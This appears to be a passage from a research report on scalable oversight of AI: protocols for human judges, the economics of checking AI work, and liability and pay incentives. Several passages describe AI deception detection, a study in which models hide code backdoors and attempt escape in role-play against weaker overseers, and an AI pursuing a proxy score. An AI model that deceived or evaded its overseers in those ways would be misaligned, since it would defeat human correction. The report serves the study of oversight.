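Marro and colleagues tested eight models on 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question for each area and the other seven tried to answer it, which gave 2,464 question-answer pairs. Questioners accepted 1,201 answers and challenged 618. People had to rule on only 44 of the challenges, or 1.8% of the original pairs. People with master's or doctoral degrees ruled on 186 claims in total, including disputes about the questions and preliminary work. If the reported 90 hours of labour covers all of these, each ruling took about half an hour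 on average.

The resulting ranking was close to the models' ranking on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. Even GPT-3.5, the weakest model, agreed with the people on 93% of the disputed claims. Marro and colleagues take this as evidence that judging an allegation is much easier than solving the problem. The high agreement also suggests that machines could soon make many of these rulings, which would put those rulings below the lower limit.

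The protocol saves human time partly because people don't examine most answers. If the questioner and answerer make the same mistake, the questioner accepts the wrong answer and no person sees it. Experts could check a sample of accepted answers, but checking them would require the full assessment the protocol was designed to avoid.

It also works only where errors have short proofs, such as a counterexample, a failed test or a contradiction. A business strategy can be poor even if no single step in it is false. Even in mathematics, when critics find no error in an answer, a better critic might still find one later.

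### Splitting a task into parts

Decomposition splits a task that is too long for people to judge as a whole into parts they can judge. In 2021, Wu and colleagues used it to summarise books. A model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. At each stage, people could compare a summary with the text it was based on, without reading the entire book.

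Splitting up the checking may not save any labour. Checking 100 parts for six minutes each takes ten hours, but ten people can take ten parts each, and each person needs to understand only those ten. But if each verdict is 99% reliable and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only about 37%. The checkers can also all miss a fault in how the parts fit together.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested decomposition on questions where an AI model had little confidence in its answer. The model divided each question into parts, people answered the parts it was unsure about, and the model combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, 18 on very hard exam questions, and 10 on factual questions that required searching. Each gain was measured on 30 questions or fewer.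 Accuracy did not improve on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model divided up the subject of the conversation, which did not help the judge notice whether an AI was behaving deceptively.

### Ruling out answers

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but a specialist may still know that an answer is wrong. A cardiologist can rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgments.

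Suppose a multiple-choice question has K options, each belonging to a different specialist. The tester picks a specialist at random and asks whether their option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the tester has an ordinary label, and otherwise the tester can rule out one wrong option. Because the tester chose at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

Let A be the model's true accuracy. When the model is right, its answer never matches the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, the two match with probability 1/(K − 1). The share of matches, m, is therefore (1 − A)/(K − 1) on average, which gives

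A = 1 − (K − 1)m

With four options and matches on 5% of questions, the model's estimated accuracy is 85%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples, even though nobody has to supply the correct answers.

The cost is a larger sample. To be as precise as n ordinary labels, the tester needs

n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

labels that rule out an answer.

| Options | Model's accuracy | Labels needed to match 100 ordinary ones |
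|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 322 |
| 4 | 50% | 500 |
| 16 | 90% | 1,656 |
| 16 | 20% | 7,100 |

The method suits questions with a few options and a model that is usually right. With four options and 90% accuracy, it saves money if ruling out an answer costs less than about a third as much as finding the right one. When no specialist can find the right answer, the alternative is no measurement at all.

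Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. On a medical exam, 300 simulated labels gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key, but single estimates were typically off by 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for 300 ordinary labels. Combining both kinds of label usually gave steadier estimates. The researchers also used these estimates to choose between automatically generated designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs beat ones made by hand.

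The experiments simulated the specialists from the answer keys, so they don't show how often real specialists make mistakes. The formula multiplies the effect of such mistakes by K − 1, where K is the number of answer options. If 2% of the labels wrongly rule out the correct answer, a model with a true accuracy of 85% appears to score about 80% with four options and about 60% with sixteen. The method therefore needs specialists who are almost never wrong in their own field. Their fields also must not overlap much.

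### Training on easier tasks

Developers could also train a machine judge on tasks that people can label, then use it to judge harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. It doesn't raise the difficulty of the tasks people can judge, but the machine can judge tasks beyond that level if its skill carries over.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level. With an added rule that encouraged it to rely on its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The gains were much smaller for predicting which chatbot answers people preferred, the task most like ordinary preference labelling.

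A student model can outperform its supervisor because general patterns are easier to learn than random mistakes. If 20% of labels are wrong for no consistent reason, the student may still learn the rule behind the other 80%. But if the supervisor always accepts a certain kind of bad argument, the student can learn that mistake too, because it is also a pattern.

In 2024, Sun and colleagues trained evaluators on easier problems and used them to judge harder ones. Yin and colleagues note that this depends on evaluation being easier than solving the problem. Developers can test whether the skill carries over by withholding labels during training for the hardest work that people can still judge. If an evaluator trained on difficulty levels 1 to 3 agrees with experts 95% of the time at level 3, 94% at level 4 and 93% at level 5, developers have some reason to trust it at level 6. But the test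 cannot reveal a kind of error that first appears at level 6.

### Measured gains for human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large test of debate with human judges, which involved 507 people across several experiments. The judges chose between two statements about scientific and technological developments outside their expertise, such as mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater made three arguments of up to 100 words.

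Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting point was low because the researchers had deliberately recruited many people with mistaken beliefs. About 90 people judged the debates in the main experiment, too few to be sure that 57.6% is better than guessing. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and the judge could ask questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

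The improvement in judges' accuracy from 41% to 57.6% still matters because adding votes now makes the majority more likely to be right instead of more likely to be wrong. Even so, reducing the error rate to 5% would take about 114 independent judges. Weighted voting among small groups raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but having the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not measurably improve it. People who were more confident after the debate were more often right, so keeping only the confident verdicts could also help. Accuracy was 75% among people with at least 85% confidence, but they made up only about a quarter of the sample.

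Carro and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

Assistance has worked better for searching documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, July 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. The cases averaged about 55 pages. For every legal requirement, an AI assistant recommended a decision and quoted the passages that supported it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

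AI assistance reduced errors most in checking the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Accuracy rose from 86% to 95%, and the check took 30% less time. If reviewers' mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three unaided reviewers would also reach about 95%, but it would take more than four times as much reviewer time.

Xu and colleagues obtained a smaller gain in May 2026. On questions where the AI had low confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

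| Assistance | People unaided | People assisted | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% | not comparable |
| Single adviser (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% | 48.8% | not comparable |
| Recommendations with quotations (Worledge and colleagues) | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| Two likely answers (Xu and colleagues) | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |

In the last two rows, assistance mostly brought people up to the AI's level. That is useful to a court that wants faster and more accurate reviews. It is much less useful to a developer that wants people to find the AI's mistakes, because a label that merely repeats the AI's opinion adds nothing to the AI's training.

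Later work found a smaller benefit from combining people with AI than an influential early experiment suggested. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues developed "sandwiching", in which people without expertise use a model to try to match experts. Participants who chatted with an unreliable model did better than both the model alone and people without help. Xu and colleagues later used a stronger model and a wider range of tasks. They combined the model's answers with those of unaided people, choosing between them by confidence, and accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

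People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it could have reached 77.8% accuracy. It was hard to know when to prefer the human answer because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, found large differences between models in this respect. Two AI systems audited medical records with almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's to reach the same reliability target.

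### When the assistant is wrong

People often follow a wrong AI assistant unless they learn of its mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI that always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or did each half the time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied on the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded participants 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time.

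Judges near the upper limit are like the group without feedback, since nobody can readily tell them the correct answer. Developers could mix in questions with known answers so that judges learn how reliable the assistant is. This would help only if the assistant is about as reliable on the other questions.

Judges can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. People wrongly rejected its advice in 20.8% of all trials and correctly rejected it in 9.7%, so their accuracy was about 64%, lower than if they had accepted all of it. One way of displaying the advice led people to accept more correct advice than another did, but also more wrong advice. More detailed displays did not help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

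An assistant may also discourage people from admitting that they cannot judge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Without a reward for accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, and adding rewards helped only partly. A buyer of labels needs judges to say when they cannot judge, because the buyer cannot otherwise tell a confident guess from a real judgment.

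Experts can be misled too. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos, and the experts who checked the ratings caught 44% of them. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If 100 of 1,000 AI ratings were wrong, experts would catch 44 of the errors and object to 90 correct ratings, so only about a third of their objections would be justified. The experts also often recognised a bad AI rating without changing their own.

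When several judges use the same assistant, it can mislead many of them on the same questions, and pooling their votes does not correct shared mistakes. Giving judges different assistants, or leaving some without one, would reduce this problem if the assistants' errors differ.

### As the gap between judge and model grows

If models improve while human judges stay the same, assistance that works today may stop working. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

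chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, while an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Each model had one rating for general ability and separate ratings for how well it played each side of a game. In the researchers' formula, skill at a game stays flat until general ability reaches some minimum, then rises steadily with general ability, and eventually levels off.

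The table shows the overseer's estimated chance of success against a model 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Picks the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Finds the secret killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Finds a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time. The estimates also allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so if three steps each succeed 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 51% of the time. The figures in the table already use the number of steps that works best for each game.

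These percentages are poor predictions of how well humans would oversee AI because the games were simple and only AI models played them. The models behaved deceptively because the researchers told them to. The hidden faults in the programs were often obvious to people, and another AI decided whether the escape in the role-play had succeeded.

How success changed with ability is more informative. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were hardly better at defeating a given overseer. In Backdoor Code they were better, mainly because they more often produced a working fault. This difference determines how much a human judge's success falls as models improve and the judge's ability stays the same. Suppose the judge now succeeds 80% of the time and the model gains 400 points of general ability. The judge's success falls to 56% if half of that gain carries over to the game, but stays at 80%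 if none does.

*FormalJudge* (2026) also found that AI judges became less accurate as the models they judged grew larger, in a test of detecting deception with models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The exception was a method in which the judge only extracted simple facts and a logic program drew the conclusions. With this method, even the smallest judge did well against the largest model.

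## When assisted oversight becomes economically necessary

A buyer who gives judges AI assistance has to pay for computing and for building and testing the assistant. Whether assistance is worth the money depends on what a reliable verdict costs with and without it. The break-even calculation below is a simple one derived for this report, not a published result.

### The break-even calculation

Without assistance, a reliable verdict costs

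w · h · n

where w is the hourly wage, h is the number of hours each judge spends on the work, and n is the number of votes the buyer has to pool. With assistance, it costs

w · h′ · n′ + m + F / V

Here h′ and n′ are the new hours and votes, m is the computing cost per verdict, F is the fixed cost of building and testing the assistant, and V is the number of verdicts over which F is spread.

Assisted oversight saves money when checking work with assistance costs less than checking it without. It becomes necessary when only assisted checking fits the budget. When neither fits, the work goes unchecked or nobody commissions it.

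The table applies this to three invented tasks. Judges earn $150 an hour, and the buyer tolerates a 5% chance of error. Assistance costs $210 per verdict, which is $10 for computing plus $200 from spreading a $200,000 fixed cost over 1,000 verdicts. The vote formula determines the number of votes from each judge's accuracy.

| Task | Unaided judges | Unaided cost | Assisted judges | Assisted cost | With a budget of $5,000 |
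|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% accurate, 1 hour, 3 votes | $450 | 90% accurate, half an hour, 3 votes | $435 | Assistance is optional |
| Medium | 70% accurate, 4 hours, 17 votes | $10,200 | 80% accurate, 2 hours, 7 votes | $2,310 | Assistance is necessary |
| Hard | 55% accurate, 10 hours, 270 votes | $405,000 | 70% accurate, 5 hours, 17 votes | $12,960 | Assistance is not enough |

If assistance only halved the hours on the medium task, a verdict would cost $5,310 and still exceed the budget. If it only raised accuracy, a verdict would cost $4,410.

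On the easy task, assistance is close to break-even, so small changes in price decide whether it pays for itself. It would not if the hourly wage were below $140, or if the fixed cost were spread over fewer than about 930 verdicts. On the medium task, assistance pays for itself after 25 verdicts, and at any realistic wage.

Assistance can also become necessary for easy work if there is enough of it. Suppose the buyer's total budget stays the same while output grows 15-fold. The budget for each verdict falls from $5,000 to $333, which no longer covers an unaided verdict on the easy task. The cost of an assisted verdict also falls, to about $248, because more verdicts share the fixed cost. The buyer now needs assistance for the easy task and can no longer afford any reliable verdict on the medium one.

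Longer work takes more hours to check, and the increase is steepest when errors are rare. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a reader who checks some of the claims in an AI-written document and accepts the document if none of those claims is false. Suppose half of all documents have no false claims and the other half have two each. For at least 80% of accepted documents to have no false claims, the reader has to check 5 claims in a document of 10, but 40 in a document of 80. If the faulty 80-claim documents had 16 false claims instead of two, 6 checks would be enough. Faulty documents therefore become harder to find when AI improves in a way that leaves fewer errors in each one.

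### When one assistant misleads every judge

The calculation assumes that judges make mistakes independently, which is less plausible when they all use the same assistant. Suppose it misleads all of them together in a share c of cases. The chance that the majority is wrong is then

c + (1 − c) · ε

where ε is the chance that the majority is wrong in the other cases. More votes reduce ε but leave c unchanged. The table shows what this does to the medium task, if each assisted judge is right 80% of the time in the other cases.

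| Cases in which the assistant misleads every judge | Votes needed for a 5% error | Cost of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | $2,310 |
| 2% | 9 | $2,910 |
| 4% | 13 | $4,110 |
| 5% or more | No number is enough | None is reliable |

A buyer who doesn't know about the shared mistakes will stop at seven votes. If the assistant misleads every judge in 4% of cases, about 7% of the verdicts are wrong, while the buyer believes the figure is 3%. Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable than split ones. Seven independent judges who are each right 80% of the time all agree in only about a fifth of cases, but misled judges always agree. As a result, about one in six unanimous verdicts is wrong, compared with one in 24 split verdicts. A buyer who saves money by reviewing only split verdicts would accept every verdict on which the assistant misled all the judges.

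The buyer could compare assisted verdicts with unaided ones on a sample. Unaided judges make mistakes too, so it would take roughly 500 unaided verdicts to tell an error rate of 7% from one of 3%. On the medium task these cost $5.1 million, which adds $510 to each verdict when spread over 10,000 assisted verdicts, and assistance is still a bargain. On the hard task the same test costs more than $200 million. Harder work increases both the savings from using an assistant and the cost of finding out whether the assistant is trustworthy.

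### Who bears the loss when nobody checks

A buyer who can afford a check may still decide against it if it costs more than the losses it would prevent. Suppose an AI system drafts contracts, and one in ten contains an error that causes a loss of $100,000. A check with a 5% chance of error catches 95% of the faulty contracts, so it avoids an average loss of $9,500 per contract, ignoring the cost of wrongly rejecting sound ones. If judging a contract is like the medium task, an unaided check costs $10,200 and an assisted check costs $2,310, so only the assisted check is worth making.

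But the firm that uses the AI compares the price of the check only with the losses it bears itself. If it bears a fifth of them, and its clients and their business partners bear the rest, the check saves the firm $1,900, which is less than the check's price, so the firm does better to skip it. The firm has to bear at least 24% of the losses before it will pay for the check. The law therefore partly determines the firm's checking budget, and a rule that made the firm bear half the losses would raise that budget from $1,900 to $4,750.

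Catalini and colleagues express this as a condition for how much a firm spends. The firm increases its spending on checks until checking a little more would cost as much as

ℓ · (1 − τ) · L_a · (the increase in the share of work checked)

where ℓ is what the firm pays for each piece of harmful work that it failed to check, 1 − τ is the share of AI work that departs from people's intentions, and L_a is the amount of AI work. Take a firm with 100,000 pieces of AI work, of which 2% are harmful. Checking another 1% of the work means checking 1,000 pieces and finding 20 harmful ones. If each would cost the firm $5,000, it will pay up to $100,000, or $100 per piece. Doubling the liability doubles this to $200, and halving the share of harmful work reduces it to $50.

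In the paper, the budget also rises with the amount of AI work. That is true of the firm's total spending, but wider use of AI does not by itself raise the upper limit on what the firm will pay for a single check. With 200,000 pieces of work, checking another 1% means 2,000 checks that find 40 harmful pieces, and each check is still worth $100.

Catalini and colleagues give another reason to expect firms to check their AI's work too little. A firm that checks pays the whole cost, but other firms can also use the tools, precedents and safety knowledge it produces. Making the firm liable for its own failures would not correct this, because it would still earn nothing from helping others avoid theirs. The paper proposes treating the infrastructure for checking as a public good.

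The paper also predicts that firms spend the minimum on checks when they face no liability. This is plausible where the harm falls on people outside the firm, but many failures hurt the firm itself. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an owner whose AI diverts resources towards a score that only approximates what the owner wants. The owner always pays for some verification, because a very small amount costs almost nothing and reduces the diversion. The cost then climbs quickly. Cutting the weight that the AI gives to the wrong goal to a quarter costs four times as much as cutting it to half.

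### How liability and insurance raise the checking budget

A party that always pays for the damage its errors cause others has the right incentive to check for them, but courts and auditors miss many errors. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proves that the party does the socially best amount of checking when its expected liability equals the damage. If audits catch one error in ten, the fine for an error that costs others $100,000 therefore has to be $1 million.

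The proof works only if the authorities can collect the fine. A company with assets of $300,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is at most $30,000, however large the fine. Compulsory insurance can solve this problem, since the insurer has the money to pay.

Insurance can also lead to more checks if the insurer can confirm that they took place. In the contract example, a firm that is liable for the full loss costs its insurer an average of $10,000 per contract without checks and $500 with them. An insurer that can confirm the checks can therefore offer a discount of up to $9,500, and the firm will spend $2,310 on checks to get it. An insurer that can't confirm them has to charge the same premium either way, so the insured firm has less reason to check than an uninsured one.

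Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to start selling guaranteed results instead of software, with the seller paying for any failure. Because the seller would both bear the losses and control the checks, it would not need to prove to an insurer that it had done the checks. But only companies with a lot of capital can give such guarantees, and Catalini and colleagues warn that a few of these companies might end up employing most of the best expert judges.

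Even a firm that bears the whole loss should not check everything. If the share of faulty contracts falls from 10% to 2%, the check costs $2,310 but avoids an average loss of only $1,900.

### Paying people to find rare errors

A firm that wants AI output checked also has to get its staff to check it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in a formal model that a firm wants at least as much human effort on each project as its workers choose to give. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School in which this problem gets worse as AI improves.

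The model concerns work in which AI produces an answer and a person reviews it, as many data-labelling platforms now arrange it. The employer can see whether the final answer is right, but not whether the worker checked it. Suppose a careful check costs the worker $30 worth of effort and finds every error, and the employer pays a bonus for each right answer. A worker who checks is sure of the bonus. A worker who simply accepts the AI's answer loses the bonus only when the AI is wrong. Checking therefore raises the worker's expected pay by the AI's error rate times the bonus, and this has to be worth at least $30. The bonus must be at least

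$30 / (the AI's error rate)

and the employer pays it on nearly every task. The table compares this with the cost of going without checks, if each error costs the employer $100,000.

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed for checks | Average loss without checks | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $300 | $10,000 | Check, for $300 |
| 3% | $1,000 | $3,000 | Check, for $1,000 |
| 1% | $3,000 | $1,000 | Don't check, and lose $1,000 |
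| 0.1% | $30,000 | $100 | Don't check, and lose $100 |

An AI that is wrong 10% of the time costs this employer $300 per task, while one that is wrong 1% of the time costs $1,000, so a firm can rationally prefer the less reliable system. Bastani and Cachon predict this response, as well as limiting the use of AI or relying on it fully and accepting the failures. On these numbers, the preference for worse AI is temporary, because the cost per task peaks at an error rate of about 1.7% and falls as the AI improves further. At an error rate of 0.1%, the cost is lower than at 1% or 10%.

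Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) reached a similar conclusion in a model of whether a person or an AI should decide. An organisation that wants the person to make an effort is more likely to let the person decide, and it invests less in making the AI reliable.

Some experimental evidence suggests that good AI makes people careless. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of different quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly, while those whose AI was 75% accurate were more alert and improved with practice. The experiment doesn't show how much it would cost to restore the attention lost as AI improves.

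Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem also affects payments other than a simple bonus. Any payment that rises linearly with the number of right answers must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other workers also fail to stop the cost from growing without limit. But the proven minimum for more elaborate schemes grows much more slowly. If workers don't mind risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, which only triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while 1/p grows 100-fold.

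The result depends on the assumption that pay cannot be negative. A fine of $3,000 for each missed error would motivate a worker as well as a $3,000 bonus for each right answer, and the employer would not have to pay the bonus. But few people would take a job with such fines, and at an error rate of 0.1% the fine would have to be $30,000.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks whose right answer is known, and pays a bonus to workers who correct it. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is $600, a careful worker earns $30 per task on average, whatever the AI's own error rate. The cost of motivating checks then stays at $30 per task, plus the cost of preparing the errors, instead of rising to $3,000 or $30,000. In simulations that assumed how workers respond to pay, combining this method with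 a better choice of which items to label cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data.

The break-even calculation assumes that judges work carefully for every hour they bill. Suppose that in the medium task a judge who copies the assistant is right 75% of the time, and that two hours of careful work, worth $300, raise this to 80%. To make that work worthwhile, the bonus for a right verdict would have to be $6,000 per judge, because the extra 5% chance of earning it must be worth $300. Seven judges would then cost far more than the $5,000 budget. If the bonus instead depends on finding planted errors that only a careful judge finds, it can average $300 per judge.

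Planted errors have to look like real ones, or workers will learn to spot them without checking the work. The safest source is the same AI's past mistakes that people have corrected, but no collection of these exists for work that experts can't judge. An employer can still plant a false step in a proof that everyone accepts, but that only tests whether workers look for the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

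Firms can also reduce the cost by using AI whose errors are confined to recognisable kinds of task. If an AI is wrong on 1% of tasks and the errors could be anywhere, the bonus has to be $3,000 on every task. If all the errors fall within a tenth of the tasks, and workers know in advance which tenth, the error rate there is 10% and a $300 bonus on those tasks is enough, which averages $30 across all tasks. The Wharton summary therefore advises firms to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

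### Experts who decide for themselves whether to verify

Doctors, lawyers and engineers often use AI on their own responsibility, with no employer to set a bonus. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models such an expert, who chooses between a safe option, such as prescribing an established drug, and a risky one, such as surgery. The AI recommends one of the two, but it sometimes hallucinates, and then its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay for a check that detects some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.

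One set of values from the paper, read as thousands of dollars, shows how the choice works. Surgery brings the doctor $4,000. In 30% of cases it goes wrong, harming the patient by $20,000 and the doctor's reputation by $4,000. A check costs $200 and finds 80% of hallucinations. If the doctor is liable for the harm, the doctor does one of three things:

- If the AI's recommendations are right less than 57% of the time, the doctor ignores it and prescribes the drug.
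- Between 57% and 95%, the doctor checks each recommendation to operate, and operates if the check finds nothing wrong.
- Above 95%, the doctor follows the AI without checking.

At the upper threshold, about 7.8% of recommendations to operate are hallucinations. Finding one saves $3,200, the average loss from operating with no useful information (30% of $24,000, minus the $4,000 gain). A check is therefore worth 0.078 × 0.8 × $3,200, or about $200, which equals its price. The doctor bears all the consequences, so this is also the best point for society to stop checking.

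If the AI's developer is liable instead, the doctor risks only the damage to reputation. That averages $1,200 per operation, well below the $4,000 gain, so the doctor always follows a recommendation to operate without checking it. But the developer now has a reason to improve the AI, because each additional percentage point of reliability saves it an average of $30 in damages per use. When the doctor is liable, the developer gains nothing from such an improvement, because doctors cannot observe it and won't pay more for it.

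Making the expert liable can therefore be better only while the AI is in the middle range, where checks matter. Once it is good enough, making the developer liable is always better. De Chiara and colleagues also considered making the developer liable only if the expert has checked. This leads to too many checks, some made only to shift the blame. And once the AI is so accurate that nobody checks, the developer is no longer liable and stops investing.

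Tools that help people find more of an AI's errors can make the AI worse, because they weaken the developer's reason to prevent those errors. When the developer is liable but experts still check the output to protect their reputations, a check that finds 80% of hallucinations also prevents 80% of the damages. An additional percentage point of reliability then saves the developer only $6 instead of $30.

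European law currently leans towards holding the developer liable. The revised Product Liability Directive, in force since December 2024, applies to AI systems and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the producer was at fault. The European Commission had also proposed a broader directive that would have introduced a presumption of fault for those who operate AI, but withdrew it in October 2025, according to the official notice cited in *Insuring the Fallback* (2026).

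### What the two models predict as AI improves

In both models, people stop checking when AI becomes reliable enough, but this counts as a failure only in Bastani and Cachon's. The liable doctor stops when a check costs more than it saves. The employer in Bastani and Cachon's model stops much earlier, because the bonus costs far more than the effort it pays for. In the example with $30 checks and $100,000 errors, a check is worth making as long as the AI is wrong more than 0.03% of the time, but the employer stops paying for checks when the error rate falls to 1.7%. Between those two rates, nobody checks, even though $30 of effort would prevent an average loss of between $30 and $1,700.

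The models also differ when AI is often wrong. Bastani and Cachon's employer can then motivate checks cheaply, while De Chiara and colleagues' doctor doesn't use the AI at all. Improvement from this low level only makes checking more expensive in Bastani and Cachon's model, but it increases checking in De Chiara and colleagues' model because experts begin to find the AI worth consulting.

Which model fits better depends on who bears the loss and who can see the effort. A surgeon who owns a practice resembles the expert in De Chiara and colleagues' model, while a contractor paid to review an AI's labels resembles the worker in Bastani and Cachon's. Most people who produce supervision data are in the contractor's position. Raising their wages alone buys more hours of review but doesn't ensure that they review carefully.

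Both models assume that everybody knows the AI's average error rate. De Chiara and colleagues found that if the public could also observe how much a developer had improved its system, making the expert liable would lead to the right amount of checking and investment. Independent tests could provide that information, but they need reliable verdicts on the AI's work. Somebody has to pay for those verdicts even after individual users have good reason to stop checking.
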